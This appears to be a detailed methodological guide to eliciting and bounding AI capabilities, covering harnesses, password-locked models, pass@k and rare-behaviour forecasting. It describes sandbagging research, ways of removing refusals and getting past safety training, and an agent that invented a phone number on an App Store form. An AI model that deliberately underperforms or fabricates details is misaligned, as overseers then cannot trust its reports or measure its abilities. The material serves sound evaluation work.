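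AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for six completions is about 26% to 88%. It overlaps so much with the interval for three that these runs alone don't establish that the newer version is better than GPT-5.5. All of these results are lower bounds, because the models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. They also apply only to networks without active defenders, because the range has none.

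### When step scores mislead

An early obstacle can hide ability at later steps. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

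Scores for isolated steps can also overstate how well a model will do on a whole task. The security company Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a set of end-to-end scenarios, after observing that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar in their much simpler task, where models were far more accurate at looking up numbers or adding them than at doing both in turn.

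A run may go wrong well before the milestone at which it stops. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An evaluator who looks only at the last milestone reached may therefore blame a hard step for a failure caused by a much earlier wrong assumption, which a successor system might not make.

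A system can also succeed by a route the evaluator didn't foresee. If it skips steps 9 to 12 but reaches the goal, strict milestone scoring counts the run as a failure at step 9. The evaluator should always check the final goal separately, and provisionally treat a completed run with missing milestones as a success until she has checked the record for cheating.

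## Elicit the best performance the system can give

The evaluator used one prompt and one scaffold for all 300 attempts. Before she draws conclusions from the failures, she has to find out how much better the system does when someone tries to get its best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which differences in elicitation changed the results on some agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

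An evaluator can also give a system too much help. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it shows it in response to some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. If the task is to translate French words, the evaluator may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but she may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. When the worry is misuse, though, she has to allow for whatever help attackers could give the system, which may include a dictionary.

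It makes sense to start with prompts, which are the cheapest method, then add tools and scaffolds, remove refusals, fix technical faults, and use expert help and further training.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Researchers knew by 2023 that cheap changes to a trained model could greatly improve its performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques for improving a model after its initial training. To compare gains on different tests, they expressed each one as an equivalent increase in training compute, the computation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

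| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Training the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
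| An agent scaffold with memory and search | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they studied improved a model's performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Any further training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The compute for GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many organisations that could never train such a model can afford. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also found that many techniques worked only once a model was large enough, so an evaluator should retry a technique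 that did nothing for the previous model.

Developers have since made the simpler techniques standard. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that basic aids add less as models improve, while complex scaffolds can add more when the model inside them is strong. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to those responsible for the software.

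Scaffolds still greatly affect measured scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the models stable. A stable ranking helps people choose between models, but it does not help an evaluator determine whether a model has reached a threshold, which is an absolute level.

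Looking for a better scaffold by counting completed tasks wastes attempts. If an evaluator makes 30 attempts with each of ten scaffolds and all 300 fail, she can't tell which scaffold is best, and her upper limit on each one's success rate is 9.5%. She learns more by comparing how many runs with each scaffold reach an intermediate milestone, such as step 12. She can then make 300 new attempts with the best one.

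### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people, so it is not the percentage of games won. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

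The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
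|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also came from different effort settings, maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%, but this explains almost none of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it did far better in the Provider Adapter than at any setting in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

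OpenAI had already described the likely cause in July, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra in September suggest the same cause.

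Astra's score of 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other models under equal conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but part of that difference came from the harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do in these games, because any developer who pays for access can turn on the same memory features. The 62.7% was a valid lower bound, but treating it as an upper bound would have been wrong by about 37 points. Neither score is much evidence of how well Astra would do messier work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

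The Standard column also shows how shrinking gains can mislead an evaluator about when to stop. From low effort to maximum, successive increases in effort added 21.1, 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. An evaluator who could change only the effort setting might have concluded that the model's limit was not far above 63%, but a change in what the model could remember added another 36 points.

### Refusals, technical faults and human help

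To avoid mistaking refusals for inability, the evaluator should ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, warns that even this version may keep some aversion to harmful tasks. Redwood Research suggests including some dangerous tasks in the compliance training to remove that aversion. The model may also imitate how a person would approach a task when another approach would suit it better.

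Technical faults lower scores in much the same way. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), exceeds a limit on requests or loses its connection. People can step in when this happens on one or two tasks, but not on hundreds of automated ones.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes "open-world evaluations" as a complement to benchmarks, partly for this reason. Evaluators give an agent a few long tasks, usually in real settings. They watch it closely, clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being measured, and read the records afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that money is better spent on a few well-supported runs when the aim is to find the best an agent can do. Large samples are also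 impractical for some tasks. An experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000, so 300 repetitions would cost about $6 million.

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the certificates, forms and review process than in the programming. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

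People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold, and an automated test might have counted them against the agent. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it had received. The records also showed that the agent made up a phone number when a form asked for one, which a pass mark would not have revealed. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was only a rough measure of quality.

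Kapoor and colleagues describe such trials as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, meaning their best-case performance. For an evaluator checking whether an agent can reach a threshold, the result is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, and it gives little information about how often the agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent did by itself, so they recommend recording every intervention and the reason for it.

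Helping with the substance of a task costs more than clearing obstacles, because it takes people who know the field. In the practice network, a security specialist might tell the system which of two approaches to pursue at step 9. If the likely attackers include such specialists, the evaluator should run some attempts with that help and report them separately. Some attackers will have resources that she cannot obtain at all. Goemans and colleagues mention classified data, undisclosed software flaws and specialised equipment, and say that restrictions on these assets make the gains from them very hard to estimate. She can only state in her claim that she did not test the system with these resources.

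### Further training, and how to test it on a hidden ability

Further training can bring out an ability that prompting has not. But if the system still fails after training, the evaluator doesn't know whether it lacks the ability or the training was inadequate. Greenblatt and colleagues separated these possibilities by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to recover it.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" trained capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The paper then tested how much performance further training without the password could restore. Since entering the password always revealed a model's full performance, the paper could measure how much of it each method recovered. The experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding faults in code and multiple-choice questions,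 mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters.

Training on good demonstrations worked best. On tasks with long answers, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

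Mediocre demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, were much less effective. The locked model learned to outperform Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which relied on training with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

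They also tried training without demonstrations, using only judgements of whether each answer was right. In one method, the model produced 640 answers per round, and they trained it on the best 64. After enough rounds, it recovered most of its ability to write code and find faults in it. The results on mathematics were worse, because the weak model it was imitating rarely produced correct answers. When they made the locked model produce random text, there was nothing to reinforce, so the method failed completely.

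If the evaluator with 300 failures rewards only completed attacks, training has no successes to build on. She could reward milestones, or show the system how an expert gets past the step where it usually stops. In the experiments, finer-grained rewards sped up training somewhat but did not change the overall results much, so she should expect the demonstration to help more.

Recovering a planted ability is easier than finding a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the model in the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to recover. In small models that had learned the password rule from the start, recovery took two to four times as much data. The experiments covered only abilities that a prompt could have brought out, not what a model might do with new tools or after much longer training. Success with a planted ability also cannot rule out that some other model is deliberately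 underperforming.

### When to stop

An evaluator has no formula for deciding when she has done enough. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, proposes as a still untested hypothesis that each addition to a scaffold brings a smaller gain than the last. One piece of evidence is that a deliberately minimal agent scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. But Astra's results show that gains from one kind of change can run out while another kind can still improve performance a great deal, so a flat curve is weak evidence that the evaluator has done enough.

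A more defensible rule is to keep going until several kinds of change no longer improve performance, including at least one change to the system's memory, one to its tools and one round of further training. The evaluator should also check that her methods can recover a planted ability of similar difficulty. If they can't, her failure to get the system to do the real task is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

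Goemans and colleagues consider a model's absolute ceiling increasingly elusive, and recommend setting the budget by asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. For example, an evaluator worried about a small criminal group might estimate that the group could spend $50,000 and three months on a scaffold, and put in at least as much effort herself. If she has to stop earlier, she should say so. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it tested its models in one simple scaffold.

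### Can elicitation ever support an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have got the best performance out of a system, and that a new scaffold or further training may bring success where every earlier attempt failed. Past scores support their argument. The Project Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score far above its earlier level, and a change of memory settings did the same for Astra. In both cases, a limit based on the earlier score would have been wrong, and the evaluator could not have known this from the score alone.

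These cases show that evaluators can't rule out someone getting more out of a model than they did, but few evaluators need to. Redwood Research argues that to set a limit on misuse, an evaluator's team only has to be at least as good at eliciting the capability as the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and its members would probably be more skilled. No team can match everyone who publishes new scaffolds and training methods, but it doesn't have to, because it can read their publications as easily as the terrorists can and repeat its tests with the new methods.

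Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this in principle. They agree that evaluators who outperformed attackers could assess an existing model's misuse risk, but think current evaluations are extremely unlikely to achieve this. They therefore disagree with Redwood Research mainly about whether evaluators can meet its conditions in practice.

Having more people and more skill than the attackers is not enough to establish that a team is better than them. ARC Prize's staff knew their test better than anyone, yet their Standard harness left out features that made an enormous difference to how OpenAI's models performed. A neutral harness suited their purpose, which was to compare models, but a safety team that made the same choice would have set its limit much too low. A developer's own team has the advantage of knowing how the model was trained, but outsiders can still find a great deal. TNW reports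 that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level. This shows how much a third party can add to a published score, though not that Nvidia outdid Anthropic, because the 30.2% was not Anthropic's best effort.

Whether evaluators can match attackers also depends on the attackers' resources. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but may not match a state with specialists and a large budget. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training and by training it further, but they lose that advantage if the model's weights (the parameters needed to run or retrain it) are stolen or published.

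Redwood Research's argument also requires conditions to stay fixed between tests. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if the model proves more dangerous. Once the weights are public, the developer can still discover the danger by retesting but can't withdraw the copies.

The argument is weakest for a system that might cause harm by acting on its own, because evaluators then have to elicit performance as good as the system could achieve by itself, and comparing it with human attackers doesn't help. Redwood Research relies on further training in this case, but acknowledges that people may be unable to demonstrate or even recognise the system's best strategy. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to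 copy the experts could have made them worse. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest here, because no amount of training on known methods will show what the system could do with an unknown one.

An evaluator can still set an upper limit for particular people, resources and dates. The evaluator might write, "A group with up to $50,000 and three months to prepare would complete this task in fewer than 1% of attempts if it used this version of the model through the developer's service and only methods published by 1 October 2026. We are 95% confident in this limit if our elicitation was at least as good as the group's."

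The 95% figure assumes that the evaluator's team did at least as well as such a group would, which is a judgement. Suppose she is 80% sure that it did, and counts the test as worthless otherwise. If she also had no prior view about the system's success rate, she can be about 76% sure of the limit (80% of 95%). Thousands more failed attempts would bring her closer to 80% but never past it. To get past 80%, she would have to improve the elicitation, for instance by giving a second team the same budget and seeing whether it finds anything the first one missed.

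## Estimate what more attempts and more computing would achieve

Even after careful elicitation, the evaluator has only 300 attempts, all under the same token limit. An attacker might make 10,000 attempts, or let one attempt run ten times as long. She cannot test every budget an attacker might have, so she has to use her own runs to estimate what more attempts or longer ones would achieve.

### The chance of at least one success

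The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The evaluator doesn't know p. If she puts her observed success rate into the formula instead, her answer will be too low on average. Suppose p is 10% and she makes ten attempts. The true pass@10 is 65%, but about a third of the time she will see no successes and estimate zero. Her estimates will average only 49%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, credit an unbiased estimator to Chen and colleagues (2021). If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

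pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 78%.

The estimator works only for k up to n, because nobody can choose 1,000 attempts from a record of 300. For larger k, the evaluator has to put an estimate of p into the first formula, and her record may not determine p precisely enough. If one of her 300 attempts had succeeded, a rate of 1 in 300 would give a pass@1000 of 96%, but the 95% interval for the rate would allow a pass@1000 from 8% to almost 100%. With no successes, the range starts at zero.

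### Why an average over many tasks misleads

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. On each attempt, a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 10 easy tasks and a 0.1% chance of solving each of 90 hard ones. Its average success rate is about 5%. The table compares its results with those it would get if every task had that average rate.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if every task had the average rate | Tasks actually solved |
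|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 41% | 11% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% |

The system solves nearly all the easy tasks within ten attempts, but most of the hard ones take hundreds. An evaluator who stopped at ten attempts per task would have a 41% chance of seeing no success in 900 attempts at the hard tasks. She then couldn't distinguish this system from one that can't solve the hard tasks at all and so would never solve more than 10% of the test.

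Success rates vary widely on real tests too. In an experiment by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, an open model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Across several tests, the share of tasks solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude, and the rise often followed a power law:

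−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and test. When most tasks are solved, the left-hand side is close to the share still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by the same factor.

This puzzled Schaeffer and colleagues, because on any single task the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. They confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and attributed the average's slower improvement to the mix of tasks. After k attempts, the system has solved most tasks whose success rate is well above 1/k, and the tasks still unsolved mostly have lower rates. If the share of tasks with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−b). With b at 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved.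 Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such group of very hard prompts. Every harmful prompt got past the model's safety training within the allowed attempts, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues use this explanation to forecast pass@k from a curve fitted to the distribution of success rates. On synthetic data, the error in their estimates of b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the averages. Tasks with success rates below one over the number of attempts mostly show up as zeros, so the method fits the curve to put the right share of tasks in that range. But the data don't show where in the range those tasks lie, or whether some of them are impossible. The power law also assumes that the system eventually solves every task. The forecast can be a useful best guess, but for an upper limit the evaluator has to use the zero-success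 bound for each unsolved task.

### Forecasting rare outputs from the highest probabilities

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict whether a rare behaviour will appear at that larger scale, even when no test query has produced it. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. Their method has five steps.

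1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. The tester can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the model's probability of producing one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, that share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
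4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that 1 query in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 0.0001, or 10^(−4), and the highest is 0.01, or 10^(−2). The exponent halves between a 1-in-100 query and a 1-in-1,000 query. Extending the line through these two points gives a highest probability of 10^(−1), or 10%, among 10,000 queries and 10^(−0.5), or 32%, among 100,000. If the highest probability in the sample had been 0.003, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been only 10%, so a few queries can change the forecast greatly.

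Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so a developer who used their forecasts as upper limits would have set the limit too low about a third of the time.

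Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003% chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the total risk by combining the extended line with the probabilities they had measured.

The method depends on the shape of the tail, the distribution of the very highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, allows three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for which the line in step 4 is straight. They also assume that the sample is large enough to reach the tail, and that users' queries come from the same population as the test queries. The sample may be too small if, for example, one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that nearly always defeats the model's safety training. A sample of 1,000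 will miss that phrase 98% of the time, and the other scores will give no sign of it. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model break the assumption that users' queries and test queries come from the same population.

The experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries, but checking them at that scale would have cost too much. The evaluator with 300 failures can't use the method yet, because she gave the system one prompt and has no probabilities above zero to fit. She could try many prompts and measure how often each gets the system to step 12, but that would only let her forecast how often the system reaches that step.

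### Longer runs in place of more runs

An attacker can also spend the money on longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests that AISI and Irregular each ran, reports that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Each further point therefore takes more tokens than the last. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 2 million to 64 million tokens adds 15 points, but the next 15 require about 2 billion tokens. The runs still cost only about $10 on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. On two practice networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get them.

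A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.

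Other kinds of work respond differently to more computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. It measured the gain from raising the usual token budget, and compared one run using the entire larger budget with ten independent runs splitting it. The ten runs counted as a success if any one succeeded.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
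|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

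On HealthBench, a much larger budget for each run barely helped, while ten fresh starts raised the success rate by 28 points. An evaluator who varied only the length of the runs would have missed this gain. On other tasks, splitting the budget lowers performance. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten separate runs would also have hurt an attacker on The Last Ones, because each run would have had only 10 million tokens and the models needed 30 million. Agents that share their results are a different case because their attempts are not independent.

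### FrontierMath Erdős

A set of unsolved mathematics problems shows how much a result can depend on the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

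Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied scaffolds. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives the results for each problem.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
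| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none solved |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so repeated attempts at the original limit would not have produced any of them. The actual attempts differed too much in budget and scaffold for anyone to calculate a pass@k from them. Epoch AI does not count the extra solutions in Astra's score.

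Astra's failures set only weak limits on what more attempts might achieve. It left 63 of the 68 problems unsolved and made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 of those. Three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This shows that those 17 problems can be solved, but not that Astra could have solved them with more attempts.

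### Someone has to recognise the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. If one attempt in a thousand produces a valid proof, the checker will find it. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts directly improved performance in programming and formal proofs, where software can also check the answers.

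Without a way to check answers, most of the gain from more attempts is lost. Suppose a system answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts. A user who collects 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer, but an answer picked at random from them still has only a 0.1% chance of being correct. An imperfect checker may not be enough. If it accepts 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, it will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one. For most of the accepted answers to be correct, the checker has to accept fewer than about 1 in 1,000 wrong answers.

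Models also benefit from a checker during a run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models submit repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 25.2 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so scoring only the last answer lowered their results. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of this loss on some benchmarks.

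The evaluator should therefore ask how an attacker would check whether an attempt had worked. Someone breaking into a network can see when he has reached the target machine, so pass@k is a reasonable measure of the threat, provided that failed attempts don't alert the defenders. A novice with 1,000 protocols for making a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory, so his chance of success is much closer to that of a single attempt.

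### Plot the curve, test it and report the budget

The evaluator should plot performance against the token budget, with the budget on a logarithmic scale. She can reuse completed runs instead of running new ones for each point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, does this by working out what each run would have achieved under a lower limit. A larger budget raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but made no meaningful difference on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. On BOTS v1, the agent often used the extra budget for more searches after it had already missed the key clue.

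One weakness of limits imposed afterwards is that an agent may work differently when it knows it has less to spend. Adamczewski and Bloom ran into this problem because their software recorded Astra's costs at about half the real amount. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 still available. They did not count a benchmark solution that had cost $405, but they couldn't tell how Astra would have paced its work with the correct figure.

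Next, she tests whether the curve has flattened. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the study treats anything under 1 point as weak growth. To meet that threshold, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. With 300 runs, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.33 points, so the curve counts as weak growth only if there are none. Even then, the true growth could be as high as 3.3 points per tenfold increase at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1 point, she would need about 1,000 runs with no success in the second half of the budget.

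A curve can also be flat for reasons that have nothing to do with the system's limit.

- The system may need more than the whole budget for its first success. On The Last Ones, a plot of completed runs would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, so she should plot milestones as well.
- The software may have stopped the runs early. When models got no feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of runs ended because the model had repeated itself, and only 2% because it ran out of tokens.
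- The remaining tasks may be much harder than the ones already solved. If the 90 hard tasks in the earlier example had a success rate of 0.0001, growth between 10 and 20 attempts would be only 0.3 points per tenfold increase. Yet 10,000 attempts would still solve 67% of the test.

If an evaluator can't afford to continue until the curve flattens, AISI and Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 10% of the time and a $20 run 12% of the time. The costs per success are $200, $100 and about $167, so $10 is the most efficient budget. But an attacker who needs only one success at a particular target may pay more, so the most efficient budget isn't a limit on what the system can do.

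Finally, she reports the budget with the result. For example, she might write, "With 50 million tokens per run, the system never completed the task in 300 attempts. The token limit ended 210 of the runs, and the average number of steps completed was still rising by 0.8 with each doubling of the budget. Our 1% upper bound on the success rate applies only to this budget."

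## Test skills, tools and agents in combination

The evaluator's 1% limit applies to one agent with one set of tools. Users can connect more tools, turn on memory or run several agents together, and she can't predict how the combination will perform by testing each addition separately.

### Two tools that only work together

Suppose the 20-step task has two obstacles. At step 8 the system needs a detail from a software manual, and at step 15 it needs something it read much earlier that has since dropped out of its history. Without tools, it gets past each obstacle 0.1% of the time. A search tool raises its chance at step 8 to 80%, and a memory file does the same at step 15. Assume it never fails at any other step.

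| | Without memory file | With memory file |
|---|---|---|
| Without search tool | 0.0001% | 0.08% |
| With search tool | 0.08% | 64% |

If she makes 300 attempts with the search tool alone, there is a 79% chance that all of them fail, and the chance is the same with the memory file alone. She could easily and correctly conclude that neither tool alone raises the system's success rate above 1%. But with both tools, the system would complete the task about 192 times in 300.

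Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. To measure it, she takes the success rate with both tools, subtracts the rate with each tool alone, and adds back the rate with neither. The result is 63.8 percentage points; it would be zero if the gain from using both tools equaled the sum of their separate gains.

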